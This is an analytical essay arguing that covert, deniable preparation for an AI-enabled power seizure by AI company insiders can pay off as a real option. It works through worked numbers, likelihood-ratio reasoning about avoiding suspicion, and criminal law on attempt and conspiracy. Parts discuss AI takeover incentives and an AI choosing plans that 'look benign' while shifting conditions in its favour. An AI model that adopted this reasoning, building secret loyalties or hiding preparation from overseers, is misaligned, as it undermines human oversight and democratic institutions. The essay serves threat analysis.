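# Covert preparation for an AI-enabled power seizure as a cheap option

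## The argument that a power seizure would not pay

A power seizure is an illegitimate takeover of a state, or of more than a state. It is called an AI-enabled coup when artificial intelligence is the main tool. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that a small group or even one person could carry out such a coup, including in an established democracy. They thought the people most likely to try were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, the few organisations that build the most capable models.

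Generals and presidents have a long record of staging coups, but company leaders are less obvious candidates for seizing power. There is a serious argument from incentives that they would be foolish to try, since they are already rich and influential and a failed coup would ruin them.

### Why company leaders are on the list

Tom Davidson, the Forethought report's first author, described the older kinds of coup in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. In a military coup, senior officers order units to occupy important buildings and then announce that they have won. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the courts, the legislature and other checks on his power until nothing can stop him. Davidson's example of an executive coup is Venezuela.

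Both kinds need a large number of people to cooperate. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that the other soldiers already back it, since nobody wants to be on the losing side of a fight among comrades. If that belief takes hold, a tenth of an army may be enough.

A company has no soldiers with which to seize power. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, asked Davidson why arms manufacturers do not stage coups, given that they make fighter planes. Davidson knew of no case where one had. He said the planes are useless without military personnel, who are committed to the rule of law, and that a country buys from several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles, because autonomous weapons need no crews and because one, two or three developers might end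 up supplying the AI behind all of them. Even so, Davidson called the corporate coup a more speculative idea than the others. The closest precedent he could offer was an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country to suit its own interests.

Davidson and colleagues trace the danger to three conditions. AI workforces could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, so orders would no longer depend on people who might refuse them. Models could have secret loyalties, meaning they are disposed to advance one party's interests while seeming to serve users or the public. And a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that help with seizing power, such as weapons design and hacking.

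All three depend on AI much more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can control robots well enough to replace human soldiers. Loyalties, open or secret, also matter little until governments and armies use such systems.

The report also doesn't estimate how many people would want to seize power, though it lists possible motives: personal aggrandisement, an ideology, or the belief that holding back would lead to disaster. An insider, meaning someone whose position at an AI developer gives access to its models or authority over them, might one day have the means to seize power but never want to. The sceptic's argument concerns whether insiders would want to.

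### The calculation

A sceptic can accept everything above and still expect no coup. A person who runs a leading AI company has wealth, status and influence with governments, and will have more of all three if the company does well. Someone who tried to seize power and failed would lose the company and their reputation, and quite possibly their freedom. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led a Russian mercenary force, began a march on Moscow and then gave it up, which Davidson remarked did not end well for him. The sceptic concludes that the leaders of AI companies will not try, because sensible people do not risk so much for such an uncertain gain.

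No published version of this argument about company leaders is easy to find, and the formula that follows is a reconstruction. Let the leader's present position count as zero. Let V be the value of a successful seizure above that position, L the loss from a failed attempt below it, and p the chance of success. The attempt then has an expected value of

pV − (1 − p)L.

It pays only if this is greater than zero, which means that pV must exceed (1 − p)L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(V + L) > L, and so

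p > L/(V + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. If V is 100 and L is 60, in whatever units measure how much the leader cares, the break-even chance is 60/160, or 37.5%. With a 20% chance of success, the attempt is worth 20 − 48 = −28, so the leader should not make it. With a 50% chance, it is worth 50 − 30 = +20. This is the all-or-nothing calculation, which compares an attempt made now with no attempt ever.

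The units are arbitrary, so only the ratio of L to V matters. If failure would be as bad for the leader as success would be good, the leader needs a 50% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If failure would be nine times as bad, the leader needs a 90% chance.

The sceptic's appeal to wealth and status is stronger than it first seems, because any improvement in the leader's lawful life both reduces the gain from seizing power and increases the loss from failing. Let S be the value of ruling, B the value of carrying on as before, and F the value of having tried and failed. Then V is S − B, L is B − F, and the break-even chance is (B − F)/(S − F). The example above fits F = 0, B = 60 and S = 160, which gives a break-even chance of 37.5%. If the company prospers and B rises to 100, V falls from 100 to 60, L rises from 60 to 100, and the break-even chance rises to 62.5%.

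Present wealth deters a leader from seizing power only as far as the leader expects to keep it. A leader who is about to lose the company therefore has a low B, as does one who is convinced that the world is heading for a catastrophe nobody else will prevent. At B = 20, the same algebra gives a break-even chance of only 12.5%. Davidson and colleagues seem aware of this, since in one of their invented scenarios the chief executive acts when the government tries to break up the company.

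Still, the sceptic is clearly right about April 2025. If the three conditions need AI far beyond what anyone had then, a company leader's chance of success was close to zero. At p = 1%, the expected value in the example is 1 − 59.4 = −58.4, and V would have to be more than 99 times L for it to be positive.

### A parallel from the debate about AI systems

The closest written argument to this one is in Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which examines when it would be rational for an AI system to try to take over the world. Carlsmith wrote about the incentives of AIs, so applying his framework to the people who run AI companies extends it.

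The question arises for an AI only if it can make plans and stick to them, and if it cares about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. A human executive already meets these preconditions. Carlsmith divides the remaining consideration, incentives, into five factors, four of which have a counterpart in the calculation above.

| Factor | What it covers | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the agent values its best plan that involves no takeover, the "best benign alternative" | B |
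| Ambition | How much it values the situation after a successful takeover | S |
| Success probability | Its own estimate of the chance that its favourite takeover plan works | p |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes the outcomes where it tries and fails | F, and through it L |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way | None |

Adding inhibition to the formula is useful because a person may want the money in a bank and still not rob it, whatever the odds. Subtracting a term I for inhibition from the value of success, V, makes the break-even chance L/(V − I + L). With V = 100, L = 60 and I = 40, it rises from 37.5% to 50%. If I is as large as V, no chance of success is high enough. Most people would presumably say this describes them, and the sceptic can reasonably say the same of most company leaders. But the sceptic's argument requires it to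 be true of every leader who ever gets the opportunity, which is much harder to know.

Carlsmith's own purpose was to expose an assumption in the classic case for worrying about AI takeover, which is that the AI is so powerful that it is virtually certain to succeed by many different routes. If p is close to 1, the loss from failure hardly matters, and even a faint preference for ruling the world is enough to justify the attempt. If p is lower, what the AI stands to gain and lose starts to matter. He recalls the thought experiment of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to check repeatedly that the paperclip exists. If that takeover has a 1% chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the plan looks much worse. A 99% chance of success fails to justify the attempt once L is more than 99 times V, and V is very small here because the AI gains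 only another check on one paperclip.

Matthew Barnett went further in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, arguing that an AI with strange goals could pursue them by selling its labour and getting rich legally. If it attempted a violent takeover, he said, it would have to spend resources on a war, everyone else, including other AIs, would have a reason to resist, and it could lose and be shut down. He saw no reason to assume that the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks.

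Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this amounted to denying that the AI could take over easily and with a high chance of success. Barnett disagreed, saying that an easy takeover could still leave the AI one paperclip worse off than a deal would have. He added that as conquest gets easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink. If that is right, V can be zero or negative, in which case p does not matter.

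Barnett's point fits company leaders better than it fits AIs. Another commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that an AI with alien values would get almost nothing from its best benign alternative to seizing power. A chief executive has a much better alternative, because people can already get rich lawfully, and many have.

Barnett also appealed to history: powerful agents with different values live side by side, and violent takeovers are much rarer than they would be if every such agent had reason to attempt one. The historical record is less reassuring than this suggests. Davidson and colleagues note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, led by military or other elites who had comfortable positions to lose. Armed forces in mature democracies have rarely even attempted coups, which the report attributes to soldiers staying loyal to democratic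 institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same. That explanation concerns p, the chance of success. If generals in these countries hold back because they would fail, technology that removes the need for soldiers would remove their reason for holding back, but it would not if they are content or think a coup would be wrong. The sceptical argument is much safer in the second case, but we cannot tell which case holds from the rarity of coups alone.

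Kokotajlo also objected that a takeover need not be violent or unlawful to be worth fearing, because an AI might spread an ideology that wins people's submission, or lobby until something ruinous becomes legal. Barnett conceded that his comment did not address a lawful and peaceful transfer of control, which limits his case. An open fight would bring large losses, but a quieter route to the same end might have a different L.

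### One decision at one moment

In the formula, the leader has only two options, attempting a seizure or abstaining for life, and chooses between them at a single moment. The formula also assumes that the leader knows p and that L is the same regardless of how or when failure occurs.

Any calculation has to leave something out, but each simplification here removes something that a real leader could use. Davidson and colleagues think that the most plausible scenarios begin with a person who wants much more moderate amounts of power and has no explicit aim of seizing the state. Such a person makes many decisions before doing anything that looks like an attempt, and the formula leaves those decisions out. The chance of success, p, also changes over time. It was tiny when the necessary AI did not exist, and it might be large for somebody who controls that AI later. With V at 100 and L at 60,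 a leader whose p grows from 1% to 50% should refuse the bet at the start and accept it at the end, even if their character and preferences stay the same. The calculation can therefore show at most that an attempt is a bad bet now, but the sceptic needs to show that it always will be.

The Forethought report allows for this, suggesting that many actors may be opportunists who would act only if they happened to find themselves in a position to succeed. It is also hard to estimate p in advance. If Singh is right, p depends on what thousands of people expect one another to do, and much of that becomes clear only as events unfold, so an actor who can wait will know more. L may be far smaller, or zero, for a leader who never gets beyond early and ambiguous steps, although one defeated in an open attempt loses everything that the sceptic says.

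A comment on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point, though again about AIs. The commenter expected that systems too weak to win would choose plans that "look benign" while shifting conditions in their own favour. A human insider facing poor odds might likewise look for a course that takes little effort or risk and keeps a later attempt possible without committing anyone to it, much like what economists call a real option. It is therefore unclear whether the sceptic's verdict holds when the choice can be postponed.

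## What a real option is, and how it changes the calculation

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do something later on known terms. The best-known kind, a call option on a share, lets the holder buy the share at a set price, say $100, until some date. If the share trades at $90 today, nobody would use the option yet. It still has a price, because good news might lift the share above $100 before that date. If that doesn't happen, the holder can let the option expire and lose only what it cost.

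A real option works the same way, except that a factory, a patent or some other concrete opportunity takes the place of the share. Stewart Myers coined the term in *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977). He argued that a company's growth opportunities resemble call options because their value depends on investments the company can still decide not to make. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, put an asymmetry at the core of the idea: the holder later acts if doing so is profitable and otherwise does nothing.

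### Why uncertainty adds value

Ordinary project appraisal ignores that asymmetry. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) gives an invented example in which this leads to the wrong answer. A drug company can spend $3 million on research that has a 10% chance of success. If the research succeeds, the company can build an $80 million plant and sell the drug. Sales will bring in $160 million if regulators allow the drug over the counter and $40 million if they allow it on prescription only. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the research will show which one to expect.

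The usual method calculates the project's expected value at the start. Average sales are $100 million, so the plant earns $20 million on average. A 10% chance of $20 million is worth $2 million, and the research costs $3 million, so the project loses $1 million on average.

But that assumes the company will build the plant whatever it learns, and no sensible company would spend $80 million to get $40 million back. If it builds only when it can sell over the counter, successful research gives it a 50% chance of an $80 million profit and a 50% chance of building nothing, which is worth $40 million on average. A tenth of this is $4 million, so the project gains $1 million after all.

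Grundfest and Huang then make the drug's prospects more uncertain while keeping average sales at $100 million. Sales will now be either $200 million or nothing. The good outcome brings a profit of $120 million and the bad outcome still costs nothing beyond the research, so the same arithmetic gives 10% × 50% × $120 million = $6 million, and the project gains $3 million. The company benefits from the better good case without bearing the loss from the worse bad case. The company in the example cares only about average profit, so this result doesn't depend on a taste for gambling.

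Waiting isn't always worthwhile. On the option to delay an investment, Trigeorgis and Reuer cite Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). From Dixit and Pindyck they take the rule that delay is worthwhile when the future is uncertain and the investment is hard to undo, provided that rivals cannot take the opportunity in the meantime. An investor who could get the money back at any time, or who had nothing more to learn, would have no reason to wait. An attempt to seize power meets the first two conditions well, because its outcome is highly uncertain and nobody can undo it.

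Trigeorgis and Reuer also warn against calling every possibility an option. A company has an option to enter a market only if something gives it a claim that others lack, such as a patent, know-how or preferential access to an investment. By that standard, a member of the public has no option on an AI-enabled coup, but an insider might have one because of their access to the models and authority over them. Calling this a "right" stretches the word, since the insider has an ability that others lack but nobody has a legal right to overthrow a government.

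### From Becker's criminal to Engelen's

Economists have applied this reasoning to crime. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a person commits a crime if the gain is greater than the expected punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the severity of the sentence. The all-or-nothing calculation closely resembles Becker's rule.

Cassimon, Engelen and Reyntjens (2013), in *Rwanda's involvement in Eastern DRC*, call Becker's rule a now-or-never decision. They credit the alternative to Engelen, who proposed it in 2004 and applied it to illegal insider trading. His model covers irreversible crimes that have uncertain outcomes and that the criminal can choose when to commit. Someone in a position to commit such a crime holds something like a call option, in which the criminal's gain corresponds to the share and the expected punishment to the exercise price.

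This changes the decision rule. Under Becker's rule, the criminal acts as soon as the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Under Engelen's, acting also uses up the option, so the criminal acts only if the net gain exceeds the value of keeping the option open. Engelen's criminal would therefore put off some crimes that Becker's would commit today. More importantly for the sceptic, Engelen's criminal may postpone rather than rule out the crimes that Becker's would never commit.

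Engelen's model also adds four variables to Becker's, which contains only the gain and the expected punishment. They are how uncertain the gain is, how long the opportunity lasts, the interest rate, and whatever the criminal loses by waiting. More uncertainty and a longer-lasting opportunity make the option more valuable. Losing a lot by waiting makes it less valuable and pushes the criminal to act sooner. A criminal who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to act before the last moment.

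Even if a criminal can apply Becker's rule again every morning, as a defender of Becker might argue, option analysis is still needed because the daily rule leaves out preparation. A criminal who follows it, and goes about ordinary business whenever the answer is no, will never do anything to make a later answer yes. This is a better reply to the defender than the one Cassimon and colleagues give, which is that anyone who reapplies the rule daily is already thinking in terms of options.

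Cassimon and colleagues applied the model to Rwanda, a state that did prepare. In July 1994 the Rwandan Patriotic Front won the country's civil war, and the defeated army, its militias and more than a million civilians fled to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. From October 1996 the new Rwandan army attacked the refugee camps and massacred huge numbers of people. The acting UN human rights commissioner said in July 1997 that about 200,000 refugees could well have died this way.

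Rwanda had been preparing since at least mid-1995. It built up a Zairian rebellion as a front, and until the war was over it denied having troops in Zaire. Cassimon and colleagues argue that, under the option model, the time to act had come by the summer of 1996. The outcome was no longer very uncertain, because the Zairian army had collapsed along with the state and Rwanda expected its foreign backers to protect it from sanctions. Waiting had also become more dangerous, since the exiled army appeared to be planning an offensive.

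Rwanda invaded again in August 1998, behind a new rebel movement, but the option model fits this invasion less well. Rwanda expected another easy victory, but Angola and Zimbabwe came to the Congolese government's aid and the war ended in stalemate. Cassimon and colleagues think Rwanda could have waited much longer, and that with a more careful calculation it might not have invaded at all. They blame arrogance after the first success. Rwanda did profit from Congolese minerals, though. By one estimate they cite, the diamonds, gold and coltan taken in 1999 were worth 146% of Rwanda's official military spending.

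Rwanda has also backed out of supporting a rebel movement. In December 2008 a UN panel reported that it was supporting yet another one in eastern Congo, and the Netherlands and Sweden suspended part of their aid to Rwanda. The next month Rwanda dropped the movement, arrested its leader and joined the Congolese army in an operation against the rebels.

This is decent evidence that people with power sometimes prepare for more than a year, hide behind a front, and act when the odds look good. It is a weak test of the model. Cassimon and colleagues include the standard formula for pricing share options in an appendix but never apply it to Rwandan figures, and they infer the regime's reasoning mostly from what it did. Someone who already knows when a war began can usually find reasons why that was the right moment. Rwanda also had an army, so the case provides little evidence about whether a company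 executive could do anything similar.

### Lawsuits that look like bad bets

Grundfest and Huang mainly address a puzzle about litigation, which resembles the coup problem more closely than the drug company example does. Some plaintiffs sue even though going to trial would cost them more than the damages they can expect. Economists have wondered why any defendant would pay to settle with a plaintiff who would lose money by continuing.

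In Grundfest and Huang's model, a lawsuit has two stages. The plaintiff pays to start the case, and then both sides learn something important, such as what a witness will say or how the judge reads a statute. The plaintiff can then drop the case or pay to continue to judgment. By filing the suit, the plaintiff therefore buys an option to continue. Grundfest and Huang prove that, in this model, any lawsuit with a negative expected value becomes worth pursuing if later information could change its value by enough.

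They also find that the timing of costs matters, even when the total stays the same. They compare it to a card game, which is worth more to a player who can put down a smaller stake before seeing the cards. As an invented example, suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning 100 or nothing, and the two stages of the case cost 10 and 60. Going through both stages regardless is worth 50 − 70 = −20. If the first stage reveals whether the case will win, paying 10 to find out and continuing only with a winning case is worth 0.5 × (100 − 60) − 10 = +10. If each stage costs 35 instead, the total is still 70, but the same plan is worth 0.5 × (100 − 35) − 35 = −2.5. The option to stop is therefore worth more when most of the cost comes in the second stage. An insider who can prepare quietly, and who risks ruin only by making an open attempt, is in a similar position, because most of the risk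 comes late.

The analogy to litigation has limits. Much of the value in Grundfest and Huang's model comes from bargaining, because both sides can share the money they save by settling early. An insider who prepares in secret has nobody to bargain with. Bradford Cornell's older, simpler model from 1990 is a closer match, because the plaintiff only learns and then decides whether to continue. Litigation is also lawful, so a plaintiff who drops a case has nothing to hide afterwards, unlike an insider who abandons secret preparations.

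### The argument in four premises

None of these writers discusses AI companies, and a published source that makes the whole argument about insiders is hard to find. The argument below is a reconstruction that takes its general reasoning from these writers and its setting from Davidson and colleagues.

1. The chance that a seizure of power would succeed is uncertain now and will become clearer.
2. Steps taken now can make that chance higher later than it would otherwise be.
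3. Preparing costs little, even allowing for the risk that someone catches the insider at it.
4. The insider can let the option lapse, and does so if the odds turn out to be poor.

If all four hold, preparing can be worthwhile for somebody who would be foolish to make an attempt today.

The claim that the chance will become clearer is the easiest to accept. Some of the uncertainty will go away whatever the insider does, because the insider will see how capable AI becomes and how far armies and governments come to depend on it. Trigeorgis and Reuer distinguish this sort of uncertainty from the sort that a firm reduces by investing, for example by selling a product on a small scale to see whether people want it. An insider might learn in that way too, by testing how much colleagues will tolerate. But the remaining uncertainty may not clear up before an attempt. If success depends on what thousands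 of people expect of one another, the insider may not know the odds until it is too late to withdraw.

The argument gives insiders a reason to take covert early steps only to the extent that those steps improve their later odds of seizing power. If a good opportunity would come along anyway, every insider already holds the option without preparing. Whether such steps exist at AI companies is a factual question, and the most plausible candidates are privileged access to strong models and secret loyalties built into them.

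How much someone risks by preparing for a power seizure depends on how likely they are to be caught and how much they would then lose. They may lose little if the early steps look like ordinary business.

People may too easily assume that the holder of an option is free to let it lapse. Grundfest and Huang assume that a plaintiff can drop a case at no cost, but they say this is only to simplify the analysis. They add that plaintiffs rarely abandon a case midway unless a judge has ruled against them. Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that earlier commitments can compel a firm to go ahead, in which case it has no option. An insider with accomplices might be in that position. The accomplices could insist on going ahead, or they could reveal the plan.

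### The example worked through

Every number in this example is invented. As before, V is 100 and L is 60. The chance of success, p, depends on something the leader cannot yet observe, such as how other powerful people would react. There is a 10% chance that conditions are good, in which case p is 0.8. Otherwise p is 0.02. The average value of p is 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098.

An attempt now, before the leader knows the conditions, is worth

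0.098 × 100 − 0.902 × 60 = 9.8 − 54.1 = −44.3.

Abstaining is worth zero. The sceptic says the leader will abstain, and would be right if these were the only two choices.

Now suppose the leader can prepare. Preparation takes effort k = 0.5. There is a chance q = 5% that somebody catches the leader while preparing, which costs D = 10. If nobody does, the leader learns whether conditions are good. Under good conditions an attempt is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68, so the leader makes it. Under bad conditions an attempt is worth 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 60 = −56.8, so the leader does nothing. A leader who has not prepared will have only a 2% chance later even if conditions are good. The plan to prepare, wait and attempt only in the good case is therefore worth

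(1 − q) × 0.10 × 68 − qD − k = 0.95 × 0.10 × 68 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +5.5.

So the leader should prepare. A leader who would never try to seize power under the all-or-nothing calculation now tries 9.5% of the time, with the same preferences.

A leader who prepares can fail to gain power in three ways, which the sceptic treats as one. The values below include the effort of preparing.

| How it ends | Chance | Value to the leader |
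|---|---|---|
| Lapse: conditions are bad and the leader never tries | 85.5% | −0.5 |
| Capture while preparing | 5.0% | −10.5 |
| Failed attempt | 1.9% | −60.5 |
| Successful seizure | 7.6% | +99.5 |

The leader who prepares ends up without power 92.4% of the time, while one who attempts a seizure at once fails 90.2% of the time, so preparing first lowers the chance of success only from 9.8% to 7.6%. But when the leader who prepares ends up without power, the average loss is only about 2.3, against 60 for a failed immediate attempt. Preparing first also reduces the chance of the ruin that the sceptic describes to 1.9%.

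Most of this comes from being able to stop. If the leader had to go through with the attempt whatever the conditions, for instance because of accomplices, the plan would be worth 0.95 × (−44.3) − 1 = −43.1, which is hardly better than an attempt now. The option lapses 85.5% of the time, so even a moderate loss at each lapse, anything above about 6.4, would mean that preparing was no longer worthwhile.

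The result also depends on the leader's chance of success without preparing, which the example sets at 2%. If that chance were 72% under good conditions, waiting without preparing would be worth about as much as preparing, and above 72% it would be worth more. The argument therefore holds only if preparation substantially improves the leader's chance of success.

### How much the leader has to learn

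The table below varies how much the leader stands to learn by changing only the gap between good and bad conditions. The average chance of success stays at 9.8%, so the value of an immediate attempt stays at −44.3.

| Chance of success if conditions are good | Chance of success otherwise | Value of preparing and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 9.8% | −1.0 |
| 30% | 7.6% | −1.0 |
| 50% | 5.3% | +0.9 |
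| 80% | 2% | +5.5 |
| 98% | 0% | +8.2 |

If the leader knows that p is 0.098 and will stay there, the option is worthless because no news could justify an attempt. Preparing would only waste effort and add risk, for a total loss of 1.0. A little uncertainty doesn't change this, because a 30% chance in the good case is still below the 37.5% needed to break even, and the leader would never use the option. Preparing becomes worthwhile when the chance in the good case reaches about 44%, which is enough to offset the loss from preparing as well. Beyond that point, more uncertainty makes the option more valuable, as it did for the drug company.

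Unpredictability is a good reason not to attempt to seize power now, but it makes preparation more attractive to someone who can wait and learn more before deciding. This answers the natural sceptical argument that nobody would bet a comfortable life on something so unpredictable.

But the example also assumes that the leader reads the conditions correctly, and Rwanda's second invasion shows why that is not a safe assumption. Suppose that bad conditions look good one time in ten. The leader then sees favourable signs 19% of the time (10% real and 9% false), and the average chance of success when they appear is only 43%. That still exceeds 37.5%, so the leader still goes ahead. But the whole plan is worth just 0.95 × (0.10 × 68 − 0.09 × 56.8) − 1 = +0.6. If bad conditions look good more than about 11% of the time, preparing is a losing plan.

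With these errors, the leader makes an attempt 18% of the time instead of 9.5%. More than half of the attempts fail, but the rest of us would still have to live through them. Leaders who know their judgement is poor have less reason to prepare, but an overconfident leader will both prepare and attack too often.

### Where the two calculations disagree

The calculations above used V = 100. If V varies and everything else in the base example stays fixed, attempting immediately has a positive expected value when 0.098V exceeds 54.1, so V must be above about 552. Preparing has a positive expected value when 0.095 × (0.8V − 12) exceeds 1, so V must be above about 28.

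Below 28, the leader has no reason to prepare or to attempt anything, as the sceptic claims. Between 28 and 552, the two calculations give different answers, and the leader has reason to prepare for an attempt but not to make one now. This wide range covers leaders for whom success would be anywhere from about half as good as failure would be bad to more than nine times as good.

When V is above 552, the sceptic's argument fails even without the option, because an immediate attempt has a positive expected value. The option then adds only the value of waiting, which can still be large. At V = 600, an attempt now is worth 4.7, while preparing and waiting is worth 43.5, because the leader avoids making the attempt under bad conditions. The leader would do better to act immediately only when V passes about 2,360. Beyond that, the cost of preparing and the 5% risk of being caught first, and so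 missing a good opportunity, together outweigh the benefit of avoiding an attempt under bad conditions.

The sceptic's best point was that present wealth and status deter leaders from seizing power. The option weakens this point but does not remove it. With ruling worth 160 and a failed attempt worth 0, as before, an immediate attempt is worthwhile only if B, the value of the leader's present position, is below about 16, while preparing is worthwhile for any B up to about 117. If B rises from 60 to 100, the break-even chance of success rises to 62.5%, but the chance under good conditions is 80%, so preparing is still worth +1.7.

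The argument doesn't apply to people held back by inhibition, since someone who would hate to rule by force has no use for an option to do so. But it does apply to people who are unsure of themselves and suspect they might one day feel obliged to take over, perhaps to prevent a catastrophe. They could want to keep the possibility open without having decided anything.

D is probably the weakest figure in the example. It stayed at 10 when B rose to 100, although a richer and more admired leader would presumably lose more if someone exposed the preparation. At B = 100, preparing is no longer worthwhile once D is above about 43. Whether the loss would stay below that depends on how the early steps look to the people who might discover them.

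## Deniability and the cost of being caught early

The worked example assumed a 5% chance of being caught while preparing and a loss of 10 if that happened. The table below varies both figures and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Chance of capture while preparing | Value of preparing if capture costs 10 | If it costs 30 | If it costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.1 | +5.9 | +5.6 |
| 5% | +5.5 | +4.5 | +3.0 |
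| 10% | +4.6 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 25% | +2.1 | −2.9 | −10.4 |

If the loss from capture is 60, capture is as bad for the leader as failing in the act, yet preparing is still worthwhile as long as the chance of capture is below about 9%. If the loss is 10, preparing is worthwhile up to a chance of 37.5%. So the premise that preparing carries little risk can hold either because capture is unlikely or because it does little harm. Steps that look innocent could help an insider in both ways, since people who see them may not investigate, or may find nothing they can use if they do.

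### How much a step gives away

A step is deniable if people with no plan to seize power take it too. The likelihood ratio measures how deniable it is. This is the share of plotters who take the step divided by the share of innocent people in the same position who take it. At a ratio of 1, the step is no evidence of a plot, and the higher the ratio, the less deniable the step.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a given executive is plotting. Among 100,000 such executives, 1,000 would be plotters and 99,000 would be innocent. If 80% of the plotters and 40% of the innocents take some step, the group that takes it is 800 plotters and 39,600 innocents. Only about 2% of that group are plotters, so the observer's suspicion of an executive who takes the step should rise from 1% to about 2%. If only 0.1% of the innocents take the step, the group is 800 plotters and 99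 innocents, and suspicion should rise to about 89%.

The plotters behave the same way in both cases, but the step is more common among everybody else in one than in the other. A step can therefore be very useful to a plotter and still prove almost nothing, because many innocent people take it too. An insider's deniability thus depends on how many other people do the same thing. If the share of innocents who take the step fell from 40% to 4%, the same conduct would raise suspicion to 17%.

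The observer's initial suspicion also matters. An observer who starts at 10%, perhaps because the executive has a history of ignoring the board, should end at 18% after seeing the more common step.

### When weak signals add up

A plotter will usually need more than one step. A 1% suspicion means odds of 1 to 99, and each step with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles those odds. Seven such steps raise the suspicion to 56%, and ten raise it to 91%. An insider who checks only that each step looks harmless on its own could therefore still come under strong suspicion.

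But suspicion doubles with each step only if the steps are independent, so that an innocent executive who has taken six is no more likely than other innocent executives to take the seventh, and often they won't be. An executive who worries about spies may restrict who can use the company's strongest model, tell fewer people about new research, and insist on approving exceptions personally. If the 40% of innocents who take one step all share this worry and take every step, and the 80% of plotters who take one also take them all, then the later steps add no evidence and suspicion stays at the 2% it reached after the first.

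Even a rare innocent explanation can protect a plotter if it accounts for every step. Suppose that 1% of innocents have a reason to take all seven steps, while everyone else decides on each step separately. About 1.2% of innocents then take all seven, compared with 21% of plotters. The probability that someone who took all seven is a plotter is then 15%, instead of the 56% it would be if no innocents had such a reason.

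An investigator should look for conduct that an innocent explanation doesn't cover. Fear of spies would explain why an executive limits access to a model, but not why the executive's own use goes unrecorded.

### Deniable, secret and legal

A deniable step can be completely public, though people often treat deniable steps as secret ones. If many chief executives keep the final say over who uses a model, another can do so without needing to hide it. A secret step, by contrast, may be damning if others find out about it.

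Secrecy can also destroy deniability. Suppose that 80% of plotters and 40% of innocent people take a certain step, and that half of these plotters hide it but only 1% of these innocent people do. Someone who learns that an executive took the step and hid it should put the chance that the executive is plotting at about 50%, compared with 2% based on the step alone. An insider may therefore have to choose between acting openly, which is little evidence of a plot, and hiding, which makes discovery less likely but much more damaging.

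Whether a step is legal is separate from how strongly it suggests a planned power seizure. A private memo on how its author might take over the country may well be legal, but hardly any innocent executive would write one. A late regulatory filing may be illegal and still prove nothing, because careless companies often file late.

### Preparation and attempt in criminal law

Criminal law mostly does not punish early preparation. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* makes a person guilty of an attempt only if they do something "more than merely preparatory" to the offence.

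The Model Penal Code, a template by the American Law Institute for states to adopt, covers earlier conduct. It applies to any "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. As vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains, courts under the Code consider what the actor has already done, whereas courts under older law considered how much remained to be done. The Code is not itself law, but Pennsylvania has enacted a version of the test, which appears in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*.

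The Code's definition of a substantial step comes close to the likelihood ratio. Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* counts a step only if it is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". A step corroborates little if 40% of innocent people take it, but could corroborate a lot if only 0.1% do. The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place of the crime, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime or that could serve the actor no lawful purpose.

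Access to a powerful general-purpose model is unlikely to count as a substantial step, because such a model has many lawful uses. A model built to be secretly loyal to one person would be more likely to count, if a court were willing to treat a model as "materials". The Code also gives the example of soliciting an "innocent agent" to carry out part of the crime. A prosecutor might try to apply this to someone who orders an AI system to act, but by then the insider would be well past quiet preparation.

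The prosecution must also prove the purpose. An insider could not defend themselves by saying that they meant to seize power only if they were sure to win. Under the general provisions of the *Model Penal Code*, as excerpted by the University of Missouri–Kansas City, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent. But someone who hasn't decided whether they would ever seize power arguably has no purpose yet. The option argument applies to such people too, and they may be the hardest for the criminal law to reach.

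The argument also depends on the insider being free to stop. The Code has a defence for people who abandon an attempt, but the holder of an option would struggle to use it because it requires giving up the criminal purpose voluntarily and completely. According to Open Casebook, giving up isn't voluntary if the reason is that detection now looks more likely or the crime now looks harder, and it isn't complete if the person is only waiting for a better time. The leader in the worked example stops because conditions turn out to be bad, so the defence doesn't apply.

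This is a problem only for someone whose earlier steps already amounted to an attempt. An insider who has taken only deniable steps probably hasn't committed one, and so needs no defence.

### Conspiracy, and plotting with a machine

The legal position changes once the insider recruits an accomplice. Under *Model Penal Code sec. 5.03* (Open Casebook), a person commits conspiracy by agreeing with "another person or persons" to commit a crime or to help plan it. For felonies of the first or second degree, the agreement alone is enough. For lesser crimes, the prosecution must also prove that one of them did something to further the plan.

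A conspiracy is also harder to get out of. To use the defence of renunciation, a conspirator must thwart the conspiracy, not just quietly drop out. Cassidy and Massing (2012), in *The Model Penal Code's Wrong Turn*, argue that states shouldn't allow the defence at all, because a conspiracy, unlike an unfinished attempt, has already done social harm. An insider with accomplices who lets the option lapse may therefore have to either turn them in or remain liable.

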